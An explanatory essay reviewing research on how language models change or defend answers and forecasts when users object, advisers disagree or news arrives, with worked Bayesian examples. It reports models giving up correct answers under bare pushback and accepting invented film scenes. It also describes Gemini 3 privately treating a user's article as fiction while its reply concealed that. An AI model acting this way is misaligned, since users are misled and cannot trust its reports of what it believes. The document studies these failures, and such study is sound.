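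So the model looks at the question again, at least when the question is easy. Copying may matter more on hard questions, where the model has less to check the answer against. The model also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers in a task where it otherwise makes no mistakes. Some of those trials included advice that supported the wrong answer.

A second possibility is that models trust what is in the text over what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers put 400 invented cities and their latitudes into the text, so that the facts appeared there along with the model's first answer. The bias remained. The model switched answers 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was shown.

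The bias also seems specific to the model's own answers. It disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model then switched 31.3% of the time when that answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. This fits the self-correction blind spot, where models fix an error in the user's message but leave the same error in their own reply.

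However, the prompt in this last test also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer, so the warning could account for part of the change. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. That describes the behaviour well, but the experiments don't show what inside the model produces it.

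### How much the advice was worth

Bayes' rule gives the right response to the advice. Let c be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. The model's new confidence in its first answer should be

c(1 − a) ÷ [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the same adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

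When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice raised it by nearly the right amount (1.1 times). These ratios are averages over many trials. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to the other option.

Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

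| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the first row is right half the time on a two-option question, which is no better than a coin flip, so its opinion should change nothing. Yet when this adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed answers in which it had up to 77% confidence. The prompt's statement that the model could change its answer is unlikely to explain this, because the same sentence appeared in the trials without advice, where the model seldom switched.

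When the first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the two biases had opposite effects. In Gemma they nearly cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only about 0.09 too high on average. Someone who tested only this condition would have concluded that Gemma was fairly well calibrated and missed both biases.

Other models had a different balance. These are the rates at which four models switched after opposing advice.

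| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is the best example of a model that rarely changes an answer it can see when no one challenges it, but usually does when someone disagrees. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and only 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible. When an adviser disagreed, it changed its answer more than 80% of the time, even with the answer visible.

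Reasoning models had little or no self-correction blind spot in Tsui's tests, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model, still held on to answers that were visibly its own. All of these models are now old. A fifth, DeepSeek 7B, could not follow the advice at all.

### Who objects, and with what evidence

Unlike the imaginary adviser, real objections don't come with an accuracy figure, so a model has to judge the source and the evidence for itself. Qi and Lerman varied the two separately in *Confident but Conflicted* (June 2026).

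The researchers asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. The researchers attributed this counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and gave it one of four kinds of support, from a small pilot study (level 1) to a large randomised trial at several sites (level 4). The researchers then showed the model its earlier position and the counter-claim, and asked for its position again.

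Qi and Lerman's measure of how easily a model moves is trust elasticity:

TE = d × (s₁ − s₀) ÷ (a × e).

Here s₀ and s₁ are the model's positions before and after, a is the level of the source's authority, and e is the level of the evidence. The factor d is +1 if the first position is 4 or lower and −1 if it is higher, so a move towards the counter-claim always counts as positive. A negative score means the model moved further from the counter-claim, which Qi and Lerman call backfire.

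For example, suppose a model moves from 2 to 4 after reading about a pilot study. If the source is the World Health Organization, the score is 2 ÷ (4 × 1), or 0.5. If the source is a Reddit user, the score is 2 ÷ (1 × 1), or 2, which is higher because the model had less reason to move.

One weakness of the formula is that it rates a pilot study from the World Health Organization and a large trial reported by a Reddit user as equally persuasive, because both products are 4. The average score also depends heavily on a model's responses to the weakest combinations, because those have the smallest divisors.

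The claims were either clearly false, exaggerations of a real effect, or reasonable but worded in absolute terms. The table gives the average trust elasticity for each group. Qi and Lerman report the last two columns as differences from the first, so the values here add the first column back.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
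| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| Grok 3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.727 |

Every model moved least on the clearly false claims, and none reversed its position on them. Qi and Lerman describe this as immunity, which slightly overstates Llama's resistance, since its score on clearly false claims was higher than Qwen's and GPT-4o's scores on overstated ones. But comparisons between models are rough, because each model wrote its own counter-claims and some may have written more persuasive ones.

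A change of position on the other claims can be an improvement. If a model agrees that something always works, then takes a milder view after seeing a counter-claim, its answer has probably improved. Trust elasticity doesn't distinguish this from giving up a sound position.

A more authoritative source also produced larger shifts when the evidence was weak. That may be partly reasonable too, because the World Health Organization is less likely than a stranger to promote a worthless study. But a user could then shift a model's answer by naming an institution, whether or not it had made the claim.

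### Pressure with nothing behind it

Several studies published or publicised in 2026 tested how models respond to users who are wrong. The broadest is a report by UNESCO and University College London, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's news story, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by offering fabricated evidence.

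*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Every model gave way on some answers, and some went as far as denying that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change.

The report's best-known figure is that, of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, misreports this as eight in ten systems changing their responses. Kitson also reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. If the 15 models started at about that level, the pressure made them abandon somewhat more than a third of their correct answers, mostly before the user had offered anything beyond doubt.

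In the same report, the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A model that can't judge evidence reliably will struggle to tell a good objection from a bad one, even when the user brings evidence.

Giving the model the relevant evidence does not solve this. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models climate claims and fixed evidence about them, then had users dispute the evidence. Under this pressure, the models failed in ways they did not when judging the same kind of material neutrally. Of these studies, this set-up is the closest to the Harbour Line case, in which a user pastes in a notice, though here the user argued against the evidence.

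Asking about a film scene that doesn't exist is a cleaner test, because nobody can appeal to new research. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. The Conversation published an account of the work in May 2026, which Stuff (2026) reprinted.

In a study led by the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), a model first writes two true and two false statements about each film or book. It then judges such statements without seeing how it labelled them. Finally, a user brings up the false statements in conversation as though they were true. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehoods nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

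In a simpler test, a user chatted with each model about a film and then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If necessary, the user asked again more insistently. Only about 11.6% of the films contain such a reference. The table shows how often each model confirmed that a film had one, and how well the model had judged its own true and false statements about films.

| Model | Own statements judged correctly | Confirmed at the first question | Confirmed by the second |
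|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate at judging its own statements, yet it eventually confirmed a Hitler reference in two-thirds of the films. Having information about films evidently did not keep it from accepting a user's assumption that the scene existed. The comparison is loose, because a model may have information about a film's plot but not about whether anyone in it mentions Hitler.

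Claude looks much the best, but its confirmation rate of 9.2% is below the true rate of 11.6%. Even if every reference it confirmed was real, it missed about one in five of the real ones. Labeling errors could explain some of that gap, since the labels came from another language model. But a model that denied every reference would score even better on a test of resistance, while being wrong about more than a hundred films.

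### Long arguments

The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, that tested seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Those topics presumably appear less often in training data, so the models' first answers may have been less firmly held.

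DeepSeek-R1 was the most easily persuaded as the arguments grew more forceful. This ranking is doubtful because it came mostly from sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

Some models also accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, a pattern the researchers call reverberation. Whether a model seems honest or stubborn can therefore depend on when the user stops asking.

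A single conversation can also make a model less firm on some claims and firmer on others. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a simulated user became more sceptical about climate science over five turns and ended in open conspiracy talk. Under this pressure, Llama stated established facts more weakly but corrected myths more firmly. Perhaps a myth is easier to recognise as something to resist, while a sceptical question about a fact looks like an invitation to qualify it.

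The most encouraging result from Arizona is that four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. But in Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o abandoned most of its answers in response to an imaginary adviser. A perfect record of correcting errors means little unless we also know how many right answers the same model would change if given a second chance.

### Apologies

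In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when users object. They asked 14 models 210 questions in fields such as health, law and history. A scripted user then objected to each answer, with wording that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Some objections attacked the model's competence or its right to give advice, and none included evidence.

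The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But in 85% of the replies they were agreeable towards the user, whether by apologising, praising the objection or expressing sympathy with it.

About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its claim, so roughly one reply in five apologised without changing the answer. This looks like what happened in the Harbour Line example. Here it is often harmless, because many of the original answers were presumably right and the apology was only a courtesy. But it makes the number of apologies a poor measure of how often the model admitted an error.

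Models dropped their claims at rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The rates did not simply follow size or general ability. They also cannot be used to rank the models by honesty, because the study did not separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's rate could be low because it was nearly always right, or because it seldom backs down.

The labels are also approximate. Another language model assigned them, and its labels for what had happened to the claim matched a human reader's in 71% of a sample. Two human readers agreed only 69% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim had been softened. They agreed much more often about apologies.

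### Why models give way

Kumaran's team suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback is part of the cause. In this method, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. People often like to be agreed with, so the training may reward the model for deferring to them.

They also argue that sycophancy can't fully explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement, and Gemma overreacted only to disagreement. This argument depends on how broadly one defines sycophancy. If it means only unjustified changes of answer, the results fit it quite well, except that the adviser was another model and not the user. Seeing its own answer also made the model resist changing it, which is a separate effect under either definition.

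*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* provides more direct evidence that training matters. It compares models before and after training them to sound warm. On questions where the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

Roughly 4 of the 11 points come from the warm models' greater willingness to agree with users. The rest reflects a general loss of accuracy from the warmth training, since the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher when users stated no belief and showed no emotion. The increased agreement is still a notable side effect, because nobody had trained the models to agree with false statements.

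### What it means when a model agrees

The UNESCO researchers challenged only right answers, and most of the scenes in the film test were invented. Studies like these measure how often a model gives way when it shouldn't, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score even though it would never correct its mistakes.

We can learn from a model's agreement that it was wrong only if we know how often it agrees when it was wrong and how often it agrees when it was right. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which its agreement should multiply the odds that it made a mistake.

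Suppose three models each get a quarter of their answers wrong. The table shows, for each model, the chance that an answer was wrong given that the model agreed it was.

| | Agrees when wrong | Agrees when right | Chance it was wrong, if it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Model C | 60% | 5% | 80% |

Model A admits nearly all its mistakes, but its admissions give the user no information about whether an answer was wrong. The user has good reason to believe Model C when it admits a mistake, although it misses many of them.

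Two experiments give separate rates for wrong and right answers. In Kumaran's test with even numbers, the model changed 74.5% of wrong answers and 8.8% of right ones, a ratio of about 8.5. In Yang and Jia's experiment with Llama, the ratio was about nine without steering but barely above one when they steered the model towards "incorrect".

Forecasts complicate this, because the user often has more information than the model. On 1 July the model has only its 90% forecast from January. If the user writes that the line hasn't opened, and users are right about such things 95% of the time, the chance that it did open falls to about 32% by Bayes' rule. The model should accept the correction, even without a notice. It should not treat a user's doubts about carbon dioxide the same way, because there it has strong evidence and the user has supplied none.

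A tendency to give way or to hold on is not a fault in itself. A model's admission that its forecast failed is evidence of honesty only if the model admits failure more readily when the forecast did fail than when it didn't, so a fair test has to score true and false admissions together. If the line had opened on 20 June and the user had sent the same complaint with a photograph of passengers on board, the model should have pointed out that its forecast came true.

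## Revising a forecast before its deadline

In the Harbour Line example, the user came back only after the deadline. A forecaster who keeps watching can revise earlier, and sometimes should even when there has been no news.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the city council will approve an extension of the line within twelve months, spread evenly across the months. That is 5 percentage points for each month and 40 for no approval within the year. If nine months pass without approval, the 45 points for those months are eliminated, leaving 15 for the last three months and 40 for no approval. The chance of approval by the deadline is then 15 ÷ 55, or about 27%.

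In general, if the first forecast was p and a fraction f of the period has passed without the event, the forecast should now be p(1 − f) ÷ (1 − pf).

| Months without approval | Chance of approval before the deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 12 | 0% |

If a model gives a 60% chance of approval within a year and still gives 60% after nine months without approval, its forecast has become more optimistic even though the number hasn't changed. It now gives the last three months the same chance of approval that it first gave the whole year.

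How far the forecast should fall depends on when approval was likely to come. If the council had scheduled its only vote for the twelfth month, nine months without approval would not be evidence against it, and 60% would still be right. If approval had the same chance (about 7%) each month until it was granted, the forecast after nine months without it should be about 20%.

A steady decline doesn't mean the first forecast was too high. In the first month there is a 5% chance of approval, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 95% chance of no approval, which would lower it to 57.9%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 60%, the same as the first forecast.

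News should change the odds according to how much more likely it is under one outcome than the other. After nine months, the odds of approval in time are 15 to 40. If the council then postpones its budget debate, and a postponement is four times as likely when approval won't come in time as when it will, the odds fall to 15 to 160, or a chance of about 9%. News that is equally likely either way should leave the forecast unchanged, however prominent the headline.

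### A new date, with the miss on record

If a model gives a 60% chance of approval within a year and the year ends without it, the model may still have good reason to name a later date, even if its view hasn't changed. Suppose its original forecast also gave a 20% chance of approval in the second year and a 20% chance of approval later or never. Once the first year has passed without approval, the chance of approval in the second is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

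An honest reply would be: "I gave a 60% chance of approval by the end of this year, and it was not approved. I now give 50% for next year." Without the first sentence, the reply would shift the deadline without acknowledging the earlier forecast.

In the ninth month, the model could also name a later date for approval, as long as it keeps its 27% forecast for the twelve-month deadline so that someone can score it. It should record both the 60% and the 27% with their dates. If approval doesn't come by the deadline, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the 27% forecast gets 0.07. The second score reflects a sensible revision, but anyone who made plans in the first month relied on the 60%.

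### Responding to a headline

Several experiments from 2026 used real forecasts. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and publishes a combined forecast. When someone commented on a question, the researchers searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. The resulting collection, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a news update.

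In EvolveCast, each model forecast every question twice. The first prompt gave the date the question appeared, and the second gave the date of the news and the headline. The model did not see its first forecast when it made the second, so EvolveCast measures how models respond to news, not whether they will depart from an earlier claim.

The researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it to rate the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 and by averaging the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The second measure reflects confidence in the wording, which isn't the same as confidence that the event will happen. Neither measure was clearly better.

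The researchers compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the human forecast between the same two dates, rather than with the eventual outcome, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong.

The researchers labeled each change as up, down or unchanged. On the 1-to-10 ratings, the models agreed with the human forecasters between 22% and 35% of the time, while random labels would agree about 33% of the time. On average, every model's confidence was further from the human reference after the headline than before it.

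The models did better when the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. For a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, agreement with the direction of the human forecast rose from 34% to nearly 49%. So the headlines contained usable information, and the model could often tell which way they pointed even when it didn't change its probability to match. When asked this way, the two larger reasoning models strongly favoured "still" (no change), a sign that they updated too little. The smallest one often answered "up" when the human forecast had fallen or stayed the same.

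Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too little or inconsistently. The evidence for inconsistency is stronger. The human forecasters could have seen everything published between the two dates, while the model saw one headline, so smaller updates by the model were partly justified. The researchers also converted each human probability P to σ(log₂ 2P), where σ is the logistic function, but rescaled the models' ratings to run from 0 to 1. The conversion turns a rise from 60% to 90% into one from 0.57 to 0.70, which makes the sizes of the human and model updates hard to compare. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

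### The pull of an earlier forecast

Models may behave differently when they can see their earlier forecasts. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 to agents whose training data ended before then. The agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. On each simulated day, an agent could search the news published so far, give or revise probabilities for up to five possible answers, and then move on to the next day. When a question resolved, the agent saw the right answer and its own score.

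The score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. A forecaster gets 1 for being certain of the right answer, 0 for giving no forecast and −1 for being certain of a wrong one.

Every agent became more accurate over the three months. The best, built on OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ended with the right answer as its top choice on about 25% of the questions. Its revisions on the Nepal question followed the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, with a short lag. But in early runs, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar until the researchers told them to update their forecasts.

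Goel and colleagues compared how well agents recover from a bad start by giving each one the first-day forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. Most improved on these forecasts, but none finished with a score above zero, even though the agents could see that the forecasts were scoring badly. An agent that withdrew every inherited forecast on the first day and did nothing else would have scored higher.

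In another comparison, GPT 5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it resolved, without seeing any earlier forecast. Its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% when it revised its forecasts day by day. When the researchers stopped supplying new articles, the day-by-day agent reached only 17.9%. Measured from that baseline, daily revision with new articles improved accuracy about half as much as starting fresh did. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, probably explains some of the shortfall, but the fresh agent also had the advantage of working on one question at a time.

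Goel and colleagues saw agents treat reasons and lessons in their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But all three models tested without notes did worse than they did with them. When a search returned only weak or old evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible probability, while agents without notes started over and jumped to a plausible answer that the evidence didn't support.

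Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, isolated the effect of an earlier number on a model's forecast. They had a model use hospital records from 2,000 intensive-care patients to forecast, at up to four points in a patient's first day, the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

The researchers ran the controlled tests on Qwen3-8B, a small model. They kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new forecast by 26 percentage points on average. The prompt already summarised the patient's measurements from the preceding 24 hours, which covered the whole stay, so even a genuine earlier estimate should have added little.

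Including the model's genuine earlier estimates made its new forecast less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. This may be partly because Qwen3-8B was a poor forecaster to begin with. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the first a higher risk only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier estimates from a better forecaster might reduce accuracy less.

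Warning the model that its earlier estimate could be wrong or outdated slightly reduced that estimate's influence but increased the average error. A general instruction to distrust old estimates doesn't help a model work out which ones are wrong.

### Weighing the new evidence

Zeng and Zhang also kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing and oxygen readings. The model nearly always moved its forecast in the right direction, and moved it further when the readings changed more. But it responded more to worsening readings than to matching improvements.

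| Change in readings | Average rise when they worsened | Average fall when they improved |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16 points | 12 points |
| Moderate | 31 points | 19 points |
| Strong | 45 points | 26 points |

Part of this difference arises because a forecast of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The researchers therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this adjustment, the difference slightly reversed for subtle changes, but the model still reacted more to bad news for moderate and strong ones.

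Bayes' rule doesn't predict this pattern. If a forecast starts at 20%, evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises it to 50%, which is about 38% of the distance to 100%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers it to about 6%, which is about 71% of the distance to 0%. So when a forecast starts low, good news, which lowers it, should move it a larger share of the possible distance than bad news does. Yet after strong changes in the readings, the bias towards bad news was largest among patients with the lowest earlier estimates. If the matched readings really were equally informative, the model seems too slow to lower a forecast.

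Outside medicine, a forecaster also has to judge who issued a report and when. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) put 287 questions to eight models, with 1 July 2026 as the forecast date. The models answered once without search and again with tools that found only material published before that date. These were separate runs, so no model was revising its own forecast, but comparing them shows the effect of the extra evidence.

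Search improved every model's average Brier score. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. With search, the models' average score went from worse than 0.25 to 0.25 or better on 41 questions, and the opposite happened on 11. On another 76 questions, the average was worse than 0.25 with or without search.

In one correction, the models without search gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate at 2.5% in July, because it had held the rate there many times in a row. The search results included a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and rising inflation. With search, every model put the chance of no change at 30% or lower. The bank raised the rate.

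Web search misled some models about an uncrewed test flight in India's Gaganyaan space programme. No model gave more than a 40% chance of a launch by 15 September when it could search only an archive of news and Wikipedia pages, but four models gave between 50% and 75% when they could search only the web. Two of these four cited a possible launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected the launch at the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch by the deadline. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to how specific a report is than to its source and date.

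Sometimes the available evidence is misleading. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. A high probability was reasonable on that evidence, but 99% was hard to justify when some forecasts were pessimistic.

### Changing when nothing relevant has changed

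A model can also revise a forecast that it should leave alone. EvolveCast tested giving models all the news since a question opened instead of only the latest headline. With the additional news, the two larger reasoning models agreed less with the human forecasters and more often changed their forecasts when the human forecast had not changed.

*RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in agents' forecasts follow real-world changes. The agents predicted which topics within a field of AI research would gain or lose share among new papers over the next six months. The researchers asked each question at five dates, six months apart, and let the agents search only papers that had appeared before each date.

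The researchers analysed four models in detail. The models' answers varied more between dates than between repeated runs at the same date, so the changes weren't only random variation. The researchers also calculated how accurate the models would have been if each question's five answers had been shuffled among the five periods. If the answers changed at the right times, shuffling them should lower accuracy.

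Shuffling the agents' answers barely changed the accuracy of their forecasts, or even improved it. When GPT-6 Sol had to pick which of three topics would gain the most, it was right 34.7% of the time. Its shuffled answers would have been right 37.3% of the time, and random guesses 33.3%. But shuffling lowered the accuracy of all four agents when they described changes that had already happened, so they could recognise a shift in the literature afterwards even though they could not predict it.

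In this experiment too, agents did not see their earlier forecasts, and they predicted a different six-month period at each date. The results therefore show that forecasts changed without becoming more accurate, which is a little different from agents abandoning a good forecast. If shifts in a topic's share are nearly impossible to predict, the best forecast of whether the topic will gain share is close to 50% at every date, and new papers should barely change that forecast.

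Needless revision is easier to identify in logic puzzles, where the right answer after each piece of evidence is known exactly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a set of these puzzles called BeliefTrack. In one type, a model has to list the rules that could explain why some triples of numbers pass a test and others fail. Suppose the candidates are that the numbers must rise, that they must add up to more than 10, and that the largest may exceed the smallest by at most 5. If 3, 8, 1 fails, the second rule is impossible, because those numbers add up to 12. If 9, 5, 2 also fails, the list should stay the same, because that triple breaks both remaining rules.

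Qwen3.5-9B failed 47% of the tests in which only redundant evidence of this kind arrived, and 60% of those in which a correction to earlier evidence should have changed the list. These rates look high partly because Xu and colleagues counted a test as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. If the attempts were independent, the 47% rate would mean that about 19% of them failed. The 47% also includes lists that were wrong before the redundant evidence arrived and stayed wrong.

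The test with irrelevant text is better evidence because it counts only cases that the model got right without it. Qwen3.5-9B failed 84% of these tests by the same strict standard. Telling the model to track the evidence carefully barely reduced this failure and made the other two slightly more common. Further training with rewards for correct lists greatly reduced all three.

A model can revise its beliefs both too much and too little in the same task. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 logic problems, using a theory of rational belief change in which beliefs should change no more than the new information requires. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they also dropped beliefs that the information didn't affect. After several revisions in a row, they kept information that had been withdrawn.

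In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B did not change its forecasts after neutral readings, and changed them by less than one percentage point on average after redundant ones. The earlier estimate was in the prompt, so the model could repeat it. In BeliefTrack, by contrast, the model has to work out the whole list again at every step, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### How studies find both under-reaction and over-reaction

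Suppose one piece of news should move a forecast by 20 percentage points and another shouldn't move it at all. A model that moves 10 points each time under-reacts to the first and over-reacts to the second, although its average movement is right. Researchers who test it with strong evidence will find that it updates too little, and those who test it with weak evidence will find that it updates too much.

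Results also vary with the model and with how researchers measure its forecast. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at first, the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so six heads in eight flips would give 70%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

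These results may overstate how predictable the larger models estimated the coin to be. The researchers used the probability that a model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, heads is the best guess for every flip. A model trained to pick the best option could therefore give "heads" a probability near 100% even if it estimated the chance of heads at 70%.

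*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing repeated games at first revised their estimates of an opponent's strategy roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but that their revisions became smaller and less accurate over longer games.

Scoring only the last answer can hide such changes. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) describes tests for connected robots in which evidence arrives in stages. The third stage often brought a weak or conflicting report. In three of the four formats for presenting the information, accuracy fell to between 20% and 25% at that stage, then recovered to between 62% and 81% at the next.

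The source of the evidence can also matter. Gemma over-reacted when an adviser flatly contradicted its hidden first answer, whereas a model given a headline about a related event has to work out how that event affects the forecast.

How far a forecast should move also depends on how much evidence it rested on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. For example, one forecaster might estimate a 60% chance of heads after seeing three heads in five flips, and another after seeing thirty in fifty. If both then see only four heads in the next sixteen flips, the overall share of heads falls to 33% for the first and 52% for the second. A revision to 45% would be too small for the first forecaster and too large for the second.

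A model that finds only "60%" in its notes can't determine which of these positions it is in. To revise the council forecast sensibly in the ninth month, it would also need the basis for the 60% and the time of year when it had expected the approval.

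## Denying the evidence or defending the earlier claim

Once the deadline has passed, a model can no longer revise its forecast, but it can still reject the report that the forecast failed or find a reason why the failure doesn't count. In two well-known incidents, models rejected true reports about the date and the news. The experiments on defending an earlier position mostly concern opinions, investments and gambling choices. Only one study, on company takeovers, deals with real forecasts.

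### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 model a day before its release on 18 November 2025, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first.

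Karpathy showed the model articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025. By his account, it accused him of making them with generative AI and listed the "dead giveaways", including tiny details in the thumbnails of image search results. He then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. With search on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

This case resembled a failed forecast in that the model had made a claim, received evidence against it, and produced new reasons to reject each piece. The search tool presumably found much the same kind of material Karpathy had pasted in. It makes some sense for a model to trust search results more than screenshots, which a user can fake more easily.

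But there was little reason to doubt the date. Companies release models months after their training data ends, and people then use them for a year or more. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so every public conversation with it would take place that month or later.

The incident is one person's account of one conversation, though Storyboard18 mentions other users who struggled to convince models of facts such as who held political office. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes a less visible case in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. She asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events. In its reasoning, the model wrote, "It seems I must treat this as a purely fictional scenario". Its reply offered ordinary editing suggestions and didn't mention that it had treated her reporting as fiction. Unlike Karpathy, someone who read only the model's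 reply could not see that it didn't believe the user.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity why the United States had done so. It used the free versions of the first three, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

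ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested reasons the user might be confused, including sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes these suggestions in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, while Gemini got the news right.

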